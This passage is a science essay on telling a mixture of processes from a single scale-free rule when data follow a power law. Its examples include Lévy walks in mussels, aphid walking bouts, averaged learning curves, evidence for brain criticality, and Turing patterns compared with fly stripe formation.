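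| Model | Adjustable values | AIC, all 3,584 steps | AIC, the 2,029 steps above 0.21 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential (Brownian walk) | 1 | 6,276 | 5,119 |
| Power law (Lévy walk) | 1 | 4,582 | 2,007 |
| Power law with an upper limit | 1 | 4,241 | 1,997 |
| Two exponentials | 3 | 1,818 | 2,051 |
| Three exponentials | 5 | 1,733 | 1,943 |
| Four exponentials | 7 | 1,737 | 1,947 |

The model with three exponentials did best on both sets of data. Someone who compared only the first three models would have chosen a power law, as the 2011 paper did. In the trimmed data, the power law did better than two exponentials, so the conclusion there depends on also testing three.

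The three exponentials had means of 0.28, 1.5 and 14.5 millimetres and weights of 0.867, 0.099 and 0.034. When Jansen and colleagues dropped the shortest steps, these means changed only moderately, but the exponent of the fitted power law rose from 1.40 to 1.98.

They also suggested what each mode might be. The longest steps, roughly the length of a small mussel, would be real travel. The middle ones would come from mussels that moved their shells without going anywhere, and the shortest from mussels that stayed still, plus errors in measuring their position. If so, 87 per cent of the recorded "steps" were not movements. They admitted that this was speculation, since the fit does not show what the modes are.

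They added that the steps longer than 7.5 millimetres follow a single exponential, as expected if these are nearly all travel. But by their own fit, only about 75 of the 3,584 steps were that long, which is few for judging the shape of a tail. Edwards, Freeman and colleagues (2012), in *Incorrect Likelihood Methods Were Used to Infer Scaling Laws*, separately questioned the scaling laws claimed for mussels and several marine predators because of the statistical methods used to infer them.

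De Jager and colleagues accepted in their reply that a mixture fits better. They preferred to keep the power law for studying evolution, because they could vary its single exponent and see which value evolved. That is a reasonable use of the power law, but it isn't evidence that mussels follow one.

They then considered where the mixture might come from. It was unlikely to be a response to surroundings, because the solitary mussels were in a bare, uniform tank. It was also unlikely to come only from differences between mussels, because most of the mussels that could be analysed separately showed a mixture individually. Eight of the twelve had made enough steps for this analysis. A mixture of three exponentials fitted four of them best, a mixture of two fitted three, and a single exponential fitted the other. That suggested a third possibility, that each mussel switches between modes spontaneously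 and so approximates a Lévy walk.

### What three modes can test

Reynolds interpreted the three exponentials as the first levels of the hierarchy derived above, in which each mode is related to the next in the same way. Physicists call the complete hierarchy a Weierstrassian Lévy walk.

In a complete hierarchy, the first mode accounts for 1 − 1/q of all steps, so a weight of 0.867 gives q of about 7.5. The ratio of the first two means, 1.5/0.28, gives b of about 5.4. The exponent is then 1 + ln 7.5 / ln 5.4, or about 2.2. This is fairly close to the 1.98 that Jansen and colleagues had obtained from the trimmed data and to the 2 that had worked best in simulations.

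Apart from the overall scale, two weights and two ratios of means describe three modes. Reynolds used two of these four numbers to set q and b, which left two to test the hierarchy. It predicts a second weight of 0.11, which is close to the fitted value of 0.099. It also predicts a third mean 29 times the first, which is well below the fitted value of 51 times.

Reynolds did not test the third weight, because the weights have to add up to one and the full hierarchy has many more modes. It can still be compared with the combined weight of the third and all higher modes, which should be 1/q^2, or about 0.018 of the steps. The third exponential alone accounts for 0.034. The second weight is off by the same 0.016 in the opposite direction, but that error is small relative to its predicted value of 0.11 and almost as large as the 0.018 predicted for the third and higher modes.

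He suggested two explanations for the third mean. There may be a fourth mode that the data are too few to reveal, since it would account for only about seven steps, or the mussels may lengthen their third mode to make up for not having a fourth. To support the second explanation, he calculated b^2 + b^3/q, which he called the average of the third and fourth modes, and got 51, exactly the observed value. But the fourth mode is q times rarer than the third, so a true average requires dividing that sum by 1 + 1/q, which gives about 44. If the third mode stood in for all the higher ones, the average would be about 90. The exact match is therefore very weak evidence that the mussels lengthen their third mode.

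The ratios between neighbouring modes are not regular either. The second mode is 5.4 times as long as the first and 8.8 times rarer, while the third is 9.7 times as long as the second but only 2.9 times rarer. The formula should give the same exponent for both pairs, but it gives about 2.3 for the first pair and about 1.5 for the second.

Reynolds thinks it unlikely that the modes came to resemble a Lévy walk by chance. He also objects that travel, wobbling and measurement error do not explain why the modes occur as often as they do. That is true, but if the modes have unrelated causes, their frequencies don't need a joint explanation. As he accepts, several exponentials with growing means and shrinking weights will often resemble some power law over a limited range.

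He proposed watching isolated mussels for a fourth mode, which should have a mean of about 44 millimetres, because mussels that find company stop searching before they need one. This is a good test, but the existing data apparently came from the twelve mussels that were already alone, so it would mainly need many more recorded steps. When Jansen and colleagues tried a fourth exponential, the program split the second into two with almost the same mean.

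In a later paper, *Weierstrassian Lévy walks are a by-product of crawling*, Reynolds (2021) argued that crawling can generate such walks. He reported them in mussels, mud snails, limpets and fruit fly larvae, and concluded that a Lévy walk need not be a search strategy. If he is right, crawling is a better candidate for a mechanism than the hierarchy alone, because it is something the animals do. There would also be much less reason to infer from an exponent near 2 that natural selection had tuned the walk.

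### Aphids that differ from one another

In aphids, the mixture is of individuals that move differently. *Evidence for intermittency and a truncated power law* analysed 65,068 data points on walking aphids and reported a power law with a cut-off. Petrovskii, Mashanova and Jansen (2011), in *Variation in individual walking behaviour creates the impression of a Lévy flight*, later asked whether each aphid moved this way or whether the power law came from pooling data from restless and sluggish aphids.

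To test this, they divided the length of every bout of movement by the average for the same aphid. Suppose one aphid walks for 5 seconds on average and another for 50. A 10-second bout by the first and a 100-second bout by the second both become 2. If each aphid's bout lengths follow an exponential distribution, rescaling removes the differences between aphids, and all the rescaled bouts should follow one exponential with a mean of 1. If every aphid's bout lengths follow the same power law, the long tail should remain after rescaling.

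The tail disappeared in the rescaled data, which fell along a straight line on a graph with one logarithmic axis, as an exponential does. Petrovskii and colleagues also compared the likelihood of the two explanations. This comparison tends to favour a shared long-tailed distribution when tracks are short, but when they included only tracks with at least five bouts, it favoured different exponentials for different aphids.

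This is much stronger evidence than the fit to the mussels, because the differences between aphids are measurable and the pattern disappears when those differences are removed. It is less clear why the bouts are exponential. Petrovskii assumes that an aphid stops when it notices a signal, such as a noise or a change in temperature, and that these signals arrive at random. But the bouts would look the same if the aphids stopped at random for some internal reason.

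### Averaged learning curves

Psychologists made the same discovery about practice. People get faster at a task as they practise it, with large gains at first and smaller ones later. In 1981, Newell and Rosenbloom found that a power law fitted the averaged data better than an exponential in all 15 experiments they examined (described in Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018, *Refining the Law of Practice*). This "power law of practice" later shaped several theories of how people learn.

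The two candidates for the average response time after N trials are

power law: A + B N^(−r)

exponential: A + B e^(−rN)

where A is the best time that practice can achieve and B sets how much there is to gain. Under the exponential, each trial removes the same proportion of the remaining gain. Under the power law this proportion is r/N, so it shrinks with practice, as though people were running out of ability to learn.

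In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted exponential and power-law curves separately to each person's data in each condition, using 17 data sets on tasks such as mental arithmetic and visual search. The exponential fitted better in most cases. The averages followed a power law because they pooled fast and slow learners. Everyone contributes to the early improvement, but only the slow learners still have much to gain later.

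The effect appears with just two learners. Suppose one removes errors at a rate of 1 per session and the other at 0.1, and both start with the same number of errors. At first, their combined errors fall at a rate of 0.55 per session. After five sessions, the fast learner has almost none left and the combined rate has dropped to 0.11, although neither learner's own rate has changed.

Murre and Chessa simulated experiments with up to 20 learning episodes, in which every learner's curve was perfectly exponential. When they averaged the curves of more than a few participants, a power law usually fitted the average better than an exponential did. A psychologist who averages the results of thirty people can therefore expect to find a power law even if none of them learns that way.

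Evans and colleagues found that a delayed exponential best described the effect of practice in most kinds of task: improvement starts slowly, speeds up and then tails off. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes another set of tasks in which the averaged curves followed a power law closely, but individual people's curves looked very different.

Finding an exponential curve for each person does not rule out further mixtures, because a person's curve is often an average too. Murre and Chessa point out that a student may learn some foreign words faster than others. If each word has an exponential curve, the student's average over all the words can follow a power law. Something similar can happen in recordings of many neurons when an unmeasured quantity affects them all.

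### Telling a mixture from a single rule

The simplest test is to separate the data by individual, as in the aphid and practice studies. This test needs long records, which Petrovskii and colleagues warn are not available for most studied species. It can also miss a mixture within each individual, as in the mussels.

A wider range of sizes helps when the number of processes is small. For the mussels, the three exponentials of Jansen and colleagues and the complete hierarchy of Reynolds predict the following numbers among 3,584 steps:

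| Steps longer than | Three exponentials | Complete hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 383 | 358 |
| 10 mm | 62 | 24 |
| 100 mm | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 300 mm | almost 0 | 0.4 |

The column for three exponentials comes from a fit to the data, so the hierarchy probably predicts too few steps longer than 10 millimetres. The longest recorded step, 104 millimetres, fits the hierarchy better, but it is only one step. The hierarchy predicts that about one step in 9,000 will exceed 300 millimetres, while the three exponentials predict about one in 30 billion.

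A few steps of that length would rule out the current mixture of three exponentials, but the absence of such steps would be harder to interpret. Every real power law has an upper limit, and in a tank of 120 by 80 centimetres, the walls would interrupt many of the longest steps whatever rule the mussels followed. Researchers could also make the mixture fit the long steps by adding a fourth process. The test is therefore most useful when they have fixed the number of processes in advance, as with walking, driving and taking the train.

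The order of the steps can also help distinguish a mixture from a Lévy walk. In a Lévy walk, each step is independent of the one before. An animal that stays in one mode for some time should make runs of short steps and runs of long ones. Shuffling the steps breaks up any runs without changing the distribution of step lengths, so comparing the original order with the shuffled one can reveal them. De Jager and colleagues recommended studying the order this way instead of fitting more mixtures to the distribution. The test cannot detect a mixture in which the animal chooses its mode afresh at every step, because those steps are also independent.

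Order mattered even more in a study of plankton by Bartumeus and colleagues, which Petrovskii discusses. When food was scarce, the times between the plankton's sharp turns followed a power law. Shuffling the data made the times follow an exponential distribution instead, so the power law had come from the order of the movements.

Knowing what happened between the steps is better still. Hills, Kalff and Wiener (2013), in *Adaptive Lévy Processes and Area-Restricted Search in Human Foraging*, had 32 people search a virtual meadow for hidden items. For half of them the items were in patches, and for the others they were scattered. The step lengths in the two groups were similar, and a power law with upper and lower limits fitted everyone better than three alternatives. (It was still a poor fit for all but four people.)

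People behaved quite differently in the two meadows after finding an item. In the patchy meadow they turned by about 65 degrees on average, compared with 30 at random points on their paths. In the scattered one they turned by 20 degrees, compared with 17. People in the patchy meadow were using each find as a sign that more items were nearby, which is not part of a Lévy walk. This also affected search performance, since paths from the scattered meadow did worse when Hills and colleagues transferred them to the patchy one.

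The most direct test is to change one scale and see whether the others change. *How superdiffusion gets arrested* (de Jager, Bartumeus and colleagues, 2014) reports the closest experiment on mussels, which varied crowding from a single mussel to about 3,850 per square metre. A power law fitted better than an exponential for 83 per cent of the tracks at the lowest density, while the exponential fitted better for 75 per cent at the highest.

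De Jager and colleagues attribute the change in the exponent to collisions between mussels. If A is the density of mussels and k is a constant, a step of intended length l is completed without interruption with probability e^(−kAl). At a density where half of all 10-millimetre steps are completed, 93 per cent of 1-millimetre steps are completed, but only one in a thousand 100-millimetre steps. Crowding therefore removes mainly the long steps. When the researchers looked only at steps that had not ended at another mussel, the exponent no longer changed significantly with density. They concluded that the mussels had not changed how they move.

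This conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Long steps are the most likely to be interrupted, so the completed steps in a crowded tank should be shorter than those the mussels intended. The formula for collisions implies that the exponent of the completed steps should still have risen somewhat, but there were probably too few tracks to detect this. The experiment shows how crowding makes movement look Brownian, but collisions would shorten the long steps of both a Lévy walk and a mixture, so it does not show which of the two the mussels were following.

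A better experiment would act on one of the suggested modes. If the shortest steps are mostly measurement error, a sharper camera should shrink them without changing the other two modes. If they are real movements, as Reynolds believes, their mean length should hardly change. Biologists have done something comparable in fly embryos, where some stripes have their own genetic controls.

One could remove the most restless tenth of the aphids. The long bouts should soon return if all aphids follow the same power law, but if the long tail came from the removed individuals, the rest should not reproduce it, however long they walk.

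Ruling out a mixture does not establish a scale-free rule, because other processes can also produce a power law. *Movement patterns of Tenebrio beetles* reports that the beetles' velocity changed gradually and at random, losing its direction over a single typical time. The distances between their turns still followed a power law with exponent 4/3 over a broad range, even though their movement was neither a mixture of scales nor a series of steps chosen from a power law.

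### Rivals, or two descriptions of the same thing?

Jansen and colleagues concluded from the three exponentials that mussels do not perform a Lévy walk. Reynolds accepted the three exponentials but interpreted them as the way mussels perform one. He regards the Lévy walk as a simple overall description of the movement and the modes as a more mechanistic account of it.

Both positions make sense in some cases. For the aphids, the Lévy walk and the mixture are clearly rivals, because the Lévy walk was supposed to describe how each aphid moves, and no aphid moves that way. The pooled power law may still be useful for estimating how many aphids will walk for more than a minute. But it would be misleading about which ones, because in a Lévy walk every aphid occasionally has a very long bout, while in the mixture the same few aphids make most of them.

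According to Evans and colleagues, Newell and Rosenbloom had considered that a learner might improve with practice through several processes, with the fast ones finishing early and the slow ones accounting for later improvement. In that case each person would have followed a power law, and the mixture would have produced it. The mixture became a rival to the power law only when researchers found that most individual curves are exponential.

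When the mixture is inside the individual, it matters whether anything keeps the modes in proportion. If some process in the mussel made each longer mode rarer by a fixed factor, the Lévy walk would be a real feature of the mussel, produced by the three modes. One could then expect a fourth mode at the predicted length, and a change in that process should alter all the modes together. If the modes are travel, wobbling and camera error, nothing keeps them in proportion, and the straight line on the graph would bend if the researchers used a more accurate camera.

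For now, the second view seems better supported. The modes are not spaced as regularly as the hierarchy requires, half of the mussels with enough data showed no clear third mode, and nobody in this dispute had identified a process that would keep the modes in proportion. Reynolds's later work on crawling might supply one, if it predicts the modes' lengths and frequencies from measurements of how a mussel crawls.

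Whether movement looks more like a Lévy walk or a mixture of processes can vary within a species. Reynolds, Ceccon and colleagues (2018), in *Lévy foraging patterns of rural humans*, followed farmers in Mexico and Brazil as they gathered firewood, fruit and nuts. About half of the searches resembled Lévy walks, with exponents close to 1.7. The rest looked more like switching between two kinds of movement, a difference that pooling all the searches would have hidden.

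## Can a stricter set of statistics identify the mechanism?

In several of the disputes over animal movement, a second statistic, such as the order of the steps, could separate explanations that the distribution of step lengths could not. Testing many statistics at once can be stricter still, but how much stricter depends on how independent they are. If a wrong rule has one chance in twenty of matching each of three statistics, and the three are independent, it will match all of them only once in 8,000 tries. But if any rule that matches the first must also match the other two, its chance is still one in twenty.

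Neuroscientists have been adding statistics in this way since 2003 to support the claim that the brain operates at a *critical point*, the boundary between a state in which activity dies out and one in which it spreads. Beggs (2022), in *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis*, explains this with the *branching ratio* σ, the average number of nerve cells that one active cell sets off in the next moment. One active cell then leads to an average of 1 + σ + σ^2 + … active cells, including itself, which adds up to 1/(1 − σ) when σ is below 1. The total is 2 when σ = 0.5 and 50 when σ = 0.98. At the critical point, σ = 1, the sum grows without limit.

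Beggs argues that a network processes information best near this point, because signals fade before they get far in a network well below it, and every signal ends in the same large burst of activity in one well above it. He reports σ estimates of about 0.98 in cultured neurons and 0.99 in monkeys, cats and rats.

### Four signatures

A *neuronal avalanche* is a run of consecutive time bins in which at least one recorded cell is active, with a silent bin before and after it. Its duration T is the number of bins, and its size s is the total activity in them. In 2003, John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz found that avalanche sizes in cultured rat cortex followed a power law. Critics pointed out that many non-critical processes produce power laws, and researchers responded by looking for more signatures:

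- The frequency of size s falls as s^(−τ), with τ near 3/2.
- The frequency of duration T falls as T^(−α), with α near 2.
- The average size grows as T^γ, and avalanches of different durations have the same shape.
- The three exponents satisfy γ = (α − 1)/(τ − 1).

The shape of an avalanche is the curve of its activity over time. The area under the curve is the avalanche's size, which grows with its duration T as T^γ, so the height should grow as T^(γ−1). With γ = 1.5, an avalanche four times as long should be twice as high. Researchers divide the time by T and the height by T^(γ−1), then check whether the average curves for different durations fall on a single curve.

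The relation between the exponents takes a few lines to derive. If avalanches of duration T have sizes close to T^γ, then an avalanche is larger than s when it lasts longer than s^(1/γ). The fraction of avalanches larger than s falls as s^(−(τ−1)), and the fraction longer than T falls as T^(−(α−1)). These fractions are equal when T = s^(1/γ), so τ − 1 = (α − 1)/γ, which rearranges to γ = (α − 1)/(τ − 1).

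This derivation requires only genuine power laws and a close link between size and duration, not a critical point. Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra (2026) object in *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* that the relation holds for scale-invariant systems whether or not they are critical. The four signatures are also not independent, because shape collapse and the exponent relation both depend on size growing as a power of duration.

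Many researchers nevertheless put great weight on the relation. In WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019), the neuroscientist Keith Hengen calls it "the only true signature of criticality" found so far.

### Networks that pass most of the tests

Touboul and Destexhe (2017), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, looked for the signatures in a simulated network that was not at a critical point. They used Nicolas Brunel's standard model of the cortex, with 800 cells that excite the others and 200 that inhibit them. They set the inhibition high enough that each burst of activity triggered more inhibition, which silenced the network.

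They had two reasons for thinking this network was not critical. The power laws appeared at all thirty settings they chose at random within this regime, not just at its edge. The network also returned to its usual behaviour within a few milliseconds of a disturbance, whereas recovery becomes extremely slow near a critical point.

The network gave τ = 1.42 and α = 2.11, close to the expected 3/2 and 2, and its avalanche shapes collapsed onto one curve. But γ was 1.50, while the relation predicts 1.11/0.42, or 2.64.

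Touboul and Destexhe then removed the connections. They simulated 2,000 independent units that fired at random, all at the same fluctuating rate. This gave τ = 1.47, α = 1.9 and another good collapse. γ was 1.4, but the relation predicts 1.9.

The duration exponent of 2 turns out to be a mixture effect like the one in the aphids. Suppose the shared rate barely changes during an avalanche, and let x be the chance that every unit is silent in a given bin. Each further bin of activity then has probability 1 − x, so durations at that rate follow the discrete version of an exponential distribution. A long recording pools avalanches from many values of x. For a very large population, the frequency of duration T becomes proportional to

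∫ x(1 − x)^T dx = 1/((T + 1)(T + 2))

with x running from 0 to 1. For long avalanches this is close to T^(−2).

These results discredit the first three signatures as evidence of a critical point, even in combination. They do not discredit the exponent relation, which Touboul and Destexhe proposed as a possible way to tell critical systems from the kind they had simulated. Touboul and Destexhe did not conclude that the brain is not critical.

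In 2019, Antonio Fontenele and colleagues applied the relation to recordings from freely moving and anaesthetised mammals, reptile brains and cultured slices of rat cortex. All of them satisfied it in some range of activity. But Destexhe and Touboul pointed out in *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?* (2021) that the study included no system known to be non-critical. When they analysed their own two models in the same way, both satisfied the relation.

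The models had failed before and passed now because the fits covered different ranges. Real recordings contain few long avalanches, so Fontenele and colleagues had fitted power laws only up to a cutoff, sometimes as low as 15 to 25 time bins. Over such a short range, the exponents depend on where the fit stops, and a small change in an exponent can change whether a model satisfies the relation. Beggs notes that the independent units would satisfy it if their duration exponent were 1.75 instead of 1.9.

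Beggs also simulated a simpler example, two billion flips of a fair coin, stepping up for heads and down for tails and counting each excursion from zero as an avalanche. He found power laws, shape collapse and exponents that satisfied the relation to within 3 per cent. A fair coin is arguably at a kind of critical point, between a bias towards heads and a bias towards tails, but that critical point has nothing to do with interactions among many cells, which the claim about the brain is supposed to be about.

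### Hidden variables

Morrell, Nemenman and Sederberg (2023), in *Neural criticality from effective latent variables*, found that even a full range of avalanches does not identify the mechanism. They simulated 1,024 cells with no connections between them. Each cell responded with its own random strengths to five slowly changing inputs that an experimenter would not see. In a real brain, these *hidden variables* might be sensory signals, activity in other areas, or slow fluctuations that the recorded network generates itself.

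With five hidden variables, the measured γ and the value predicted from the relation were both 1.24. In a second set of simulations, with inputs that changed twice as fast, the measured value was 1.27 and the predicted value was 1.25. With a single hidden variable at that faster speed, avalanche sizes did not follow a power law, so the model failed the test. It passed once the variable's typical timescale exceeded about 10,000 time steps, or 30 seconds if each step lasts 3 milliseconds. Morrell and colleagues suspect that the model passes more easily with five variables because their combined strength changes more slowly than any one of them.

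| System | τ | α | γ measured | γ from the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical branching process (theory) | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Brunel network away from a critical point | 1.42 | 2.11 | 1.50 | 2.64 |
| Independent units with a shared rate | 1.47 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Coin flips | 1.32 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| Five hidden variables | 1.89 | 2.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Typical recordings | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.1 to 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.3 |

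The exponent relation had seemed a good test partly because the two non-critical models that Touboul and Destexhe tried had failed it. That was a reason to reject those two models, at least if one could observe enough long avalanches, but it was weak evidence about untried models. Any statistic excludes only some rival models, and researchers have to run the models to learn which ones.

The extra statistics did exclude some candidates. Viola Priesemann and Oren Shriki could tune their model, which has a varying outside input, to τ = 1.5 and α = 2, but it gave γ = 1 instead of 2. A bigger problem for the original hypothesis is that the typical recordings in the table do not fit a critical branching process, which requires γ = 2.

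Researchers who accept any exponents that satisfy the relation have therefore dropped two definite predictions, 3/2 and 2, and kept a looser one. They may be right, because the exponents also depend on the width of the time bins and the number of cells recorded. On one account, called *quasicriticality*, outside stimuli push the brain slightly away from its critical point and shift the exponents while roughly preserving the relation. This account could be true, but accepting it makes the exponents less useful as a test.

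### Changing the balance of excitation and inhibition

Beggs's main defence is that models driven by random input, unlike real neural networks, do not produce their signatures through interactions between cells, do not transmit information well, and have no long-range correlations in time.

Another statistic is the exponent H, which measures long-range correlations. Making a record L times as long multiplies its standard deviation by L^H. A process without memory has H = 0.5, so a record 100 times as long varies 10 times as much. Recordings from the human scalp give H between 0.55 and 0.85, and with H = 0.75 the factor would be 32. This excludes the coin, but Beggs concedes that a simple feedback term might give random walks long-range correlations too. Several hidden variables with different timescales could probably also produce them, just as a few pooled exponentials can approximate a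 power law.

His evidence about interactions is better, because it comes from experiments that change the brain. *Does the brain’s E:I balance really shape long-range temporal correlations?* describes the ratio of excitation to inhibition as the most popular candidate for what tunes the brain to its critical point, and drugs can alter this ratio. In slices of cortex, picrotoxin, which blocks inhibition, disrupted the power law, and the activity moved back towards a power law when the experimenters washed the drug out. Blocking excitation also disrupted the power law. In living animals, a drug that weakens inhibition produced too many large avalanches for a power law, and one that strengthens inhibition produced too few.

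Beggs argues that if cells only followed a shared outside signal, drugs that act on the connections between them should make no difference. This is a good argument against the coin and the independent units, but a much weaker one against Brunel's network, whose behaviour depends on its connections however they are set. Beggs turned off this network's random input, varied the inhibition, and showed that the network has a critical point. This does not show that the avalanches Touboul and Destexhe recorded at a different setting came from that point.

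The drugs might also have similar effects in a network with hidden variables. In Morrell and colleagues' simulations, scaling disappeared when the cells' firing threshold was very low, because activity never stopped. It also disappeared when the threshold was high and the inputs weak, because all the avalanches were small. Blocking inhibition should make cells fire more easily, and strengthening it should make them fire less easily, so both drug effects are roughly what one would expect from such a network.

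When experimenters stimulated slices of cortex at ten different strengths, the responses carried the most information about the stimulus when the avalanches were closest to a power law. Drugs that moved the slices away from a power law in either direction reduced the information. This result is harder for the rival models to explain. Morrell and colleagues' model gives no particular reason to expect it, since its power laws occur both in networks that carry a lot of information and in networks that carry little. Sipling and colleagues reply that long-range correlations might be enough to improve performance without a critical point. This is possible, but they would need to show that these correlations also make information peak where the avalanches are closest to a power law.

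Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, made a much smaller change, using light to trigger a few extra spikes in single cells of awake mice while recording from hundreds of neighbours. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15 per cent of the neighbours fired more and fewer than 1 per cent fired less. Among the neighbours that fired more, the response grew roughly as the 0.3 power of the number of spikes in the target cell, so doubling the spikes increased their response by about 23 per cent.

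Independent units cannot do this, because extra spikes in one would have no effect on the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues also found that simulated networks near a critical point respond with similar scaling. This is another matched exponent, and it favours a critical point only over networks that would have responded differently.

In 2019, Hengen's group reported that after they covered one eye in rats, the power laws in the visual cortex disappeared and then returned over about a day. The group concluded that the brain tunes itself back to a critical point. Morrell and colleagues suggest instead that the cells were adjusting their sensitivity to a weaker input, while Sipling and colleagues suggest that slow processes in the cells needed time to build up again. The recovery is good evidence that something regulates the activity, but it doesn't show what the regulation is for.

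### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Supporters have become more ambitious about the theory and more critical of their own tests. In 2025, Hengen and the physicist Woodrow Shew published a review arguing that criticality is a set point that the brain actively maintains, and they discussed it in an interview with The Transmitter (2025). The exponent relation is still in use, and *Meditation induces shifts in neural oscillations, brain complexity, and critical dynamics* treats it as a "fairly reliable indicator" of how far a brain is from criticality.

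In October 2026, however, Hengen and Shew co-wrote a paper that includes the relation in "a zoo of ad hoc tools" (Sooter, Fontenele and colleagues, 2026, *Defining and measuring proximity to criticality based on univariate time series*). They also acknowledge that nobody knows the brain's phase diagram, the map of which settings produce which kind of activity, and that this undermines confidence in claims of criticality.

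They propose a single measure with a firmer basis. They fit a model that predicts each value of a recording as a weighted sum of earlier values plus noise. If the weights add up to 1, the model is critical. Otherwise, they find the nearest critical model and calculate how quickly the two could be told apart from data, in bits per unit of time. By this measure, the cortex of mice and rats is closest to criticality when the animals are awake.

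This method is clearly better for comparing sleep with waking because it doesn't depend on fitting several power laws. But it measures how activity behaves over time, not what causes that behaviour. A random walk, which is just a running sum of coin flips, has a single weight of 1 and so counts as exactly critical. A slowly drifting hidden variable should also count as close to critical.

Other recent work has made the claim less definite. *Optimal Griffiths Phase in Heterogeneous Human Brain Networks* (2025) reports that exponents from human brain scans differ between people but fall along the line that the relation predicts. It places the brain in an extended critical region instead of at a single point. In *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*, Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (2026) found that overlapping networks in the visual cortex of mice lie at different distances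 from the critical point, and that the networks linked to arousal are the closest.

Sipling and colleagues also believe that the brain operates in a broad region, but one unrelated to a critical point. Cells need energy and chemical supplies to fire, and these recover much more slowly than the cells fire, so the supplies left at any moment reflect recent activity. In simulations of cells on a grid, this slow recovery produced power laws when the recovery time fell within a roughly threefold range. Below that range there was little activity, and above it the activity never stopped.

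They argue that their mechanism has all three features that Beggs requires. Their argument is reasonable for interactions and long-range correlations, but weaker for information processing, because there they rely largely on a computing method inspired by similar physics rather than on neural tissue.

Sipling and colleagues also propose an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. Researchers would give cultured neurons increasing doses of 2-deoxyglucose, which reduces energy production and should therefore slow the recovery of supplies. The power law should soon give way to an exponential if the neurons are at a critical point, but persist if they are in a broad region.

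The drug could also change the firing directly, so the experimenters would have to measure how excitable the cells are as well as how fast their supplies recover. They would also need to work quickly, because if neurons can tune themselves back to a critical point within about a day, as Hengen's group concluded from the rats, a power law still present after several days would fit both accounts.

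## What evidence turns a possible mechanism into a proven one?

Biologists who study embryos have done many experiments like the one proposed with 2-deoxyglucose. Some of the best known concern what the mathematician Alan Turing called a "possible mechanism" by which a uniform tissue could develop stripes or spots without a template. Biologists have since found that his mechanism probably explains several patterns, but that one striped pattern resembling those it would produce forms in a different way.

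### How two substances can make a pattern

Diffusion normally evens out differences, as when ink spreads through water. Turing (1952), in *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*, showed that it can do the opposite when two chemicals react with each other and spread at different speeds. Biologists now call one of them the activator and the other the inhibitor. The activator increases the production of both, while the inhibitor reduces the production of both and spreads faster. A pattern then forms like this:

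1. By chance, one spot has slightly more activator than its surroundings.
2. The activator there makes more of itself, and more inhibitor as well.
3. Much of the inhibitor spreads away, so too little stays behind to stop the activator from increasing.
4. Around the spot, inhibitor arrives faster than activator does, and the activator there declines.
5. Further away the inhibitor is too dilute to matter, so another peak can start.

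This is *short-range activation and long-range inhibition*.

Turing gave an example with two cells. In each cell, reactions produce the activator at the rate 5X − 6Y + 1 and the inhibitor at the rate 6X − 7Y + 1, where X and Y are their concentrations. When X and Y are both 1 in both cells, nothing changes. Turing started one cell at X = 1.06 and Y = 1.02, and the other at X = 0.94 and Y = 0.98. The activator moves between the cells at a rate of 0.5 per unit of difference in its concentration, and the inhibitor at 4.5 per unit of difference in its own.

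| First cell | Activator | Inhibitor |
|---|---|---|
| Gained from reactions | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Lost to the second cell | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Net gain | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The second cell loses what the first one gains, and the difference between them grows about sevenfold in each unit of time. Both cells would return to X = Y = 1 if they could not exchange chemicals, or if the two chemicals diffused at the same rate, whatever that rate was.

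Turing then considered a ring of cells. With the rates from his two-cell example, his equations imply that a ripple which repeats every w cells grows at the rate

−1 − 2.5q + 2√(q² + 6q)

where q = 4 sin²(π/w).

| Length of ripple (cells) | Growth rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.46 |
| 20 | 0.30 |
| 30 | −0.08 |

Ripples four cells long grow fastest and soon dominate, so a ring of 20 cells should develop five peaks and a ring of 40 cells should develop ten. Shorter ripples grow more slowly because activator leaks from each peak into the troughs beside it. Very long ripples die away because the inhibitor does not spread far enough from the peak that produces it.

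Turing called the preferred spacing the "chemical wave-length". In a continuous tissue it is proportional to √(D/R), where D stands for the diffusion rates and R for the reaction rates. The spacing doubles if both chemicals diffuse four times as fast, and halves if all the reactions run four times as fast. A larger tissue gets more peaks, roughly the same distance apart.

The reactions in the example were imaginary. Turing wrote that specifying actual substances and conditions "would settle the matter finally", but he meant only whether such reactions could exist. Showing that an embryo uses them requires much more evidence.

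### The fly stripes that misled modellers

In a fruit-fly embryo, the gene *even-skipped* is active in seven regular stripes, which the embryo needs to form its body segments. According to *Patterning with clocks and genetic cascades*, a 2021 review, this simple pattern tempted modellers to propose a mechanism like Turing's. Experiments then showed that the fly positions its stripes in a much less elegant way.

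*Regulation of even-skipped stripe 2 in the Drosophila embryo* (1992) describes how experimenters isolated the DNA responsible for the second stripe. They attached pieces of DNA from beside the *even-skipped* gene to *lacZ*, a bacterial gene whose activity is easy to see in a stained embryo. A piece of about 480 base pairs (the letters of DNA) was enough to switch on *lacZ* in a single stripe where stripe 2 normally appears.

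Four proteins bind to this piece of DNA. Two of them, Bicoid and Hunchback, switch the gene on, and they are present only in the front part of the embryo. Giant switches it off in front of the stripe, and Krüppel switches it off behind. As *Transcriptional enhancers and their communication with gene promoters* explains, this leaves a band only two or three cells wide in which the gene can be active. An earlier paper, *Transcriptional regulation of a pair-rule stripe in Drosophila* (1991), supported this account with several kinds of evidence, including tests of how the proteins bind to DNA.

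Other elements produce the other stripes. *Regulation of two pair-rule stripes by a single enhancer* (1996) describes one that produces stripes 3 and 7 together. SDB Online, a site of the Society for Developmental Biology, lists separate elements for stripes 1 and 5 and a shared one for stripes 4 and 6. Stripe 5 has the same two repressors as stripe 2 but in the opposite order, with Krüppel in front and Giant behind.

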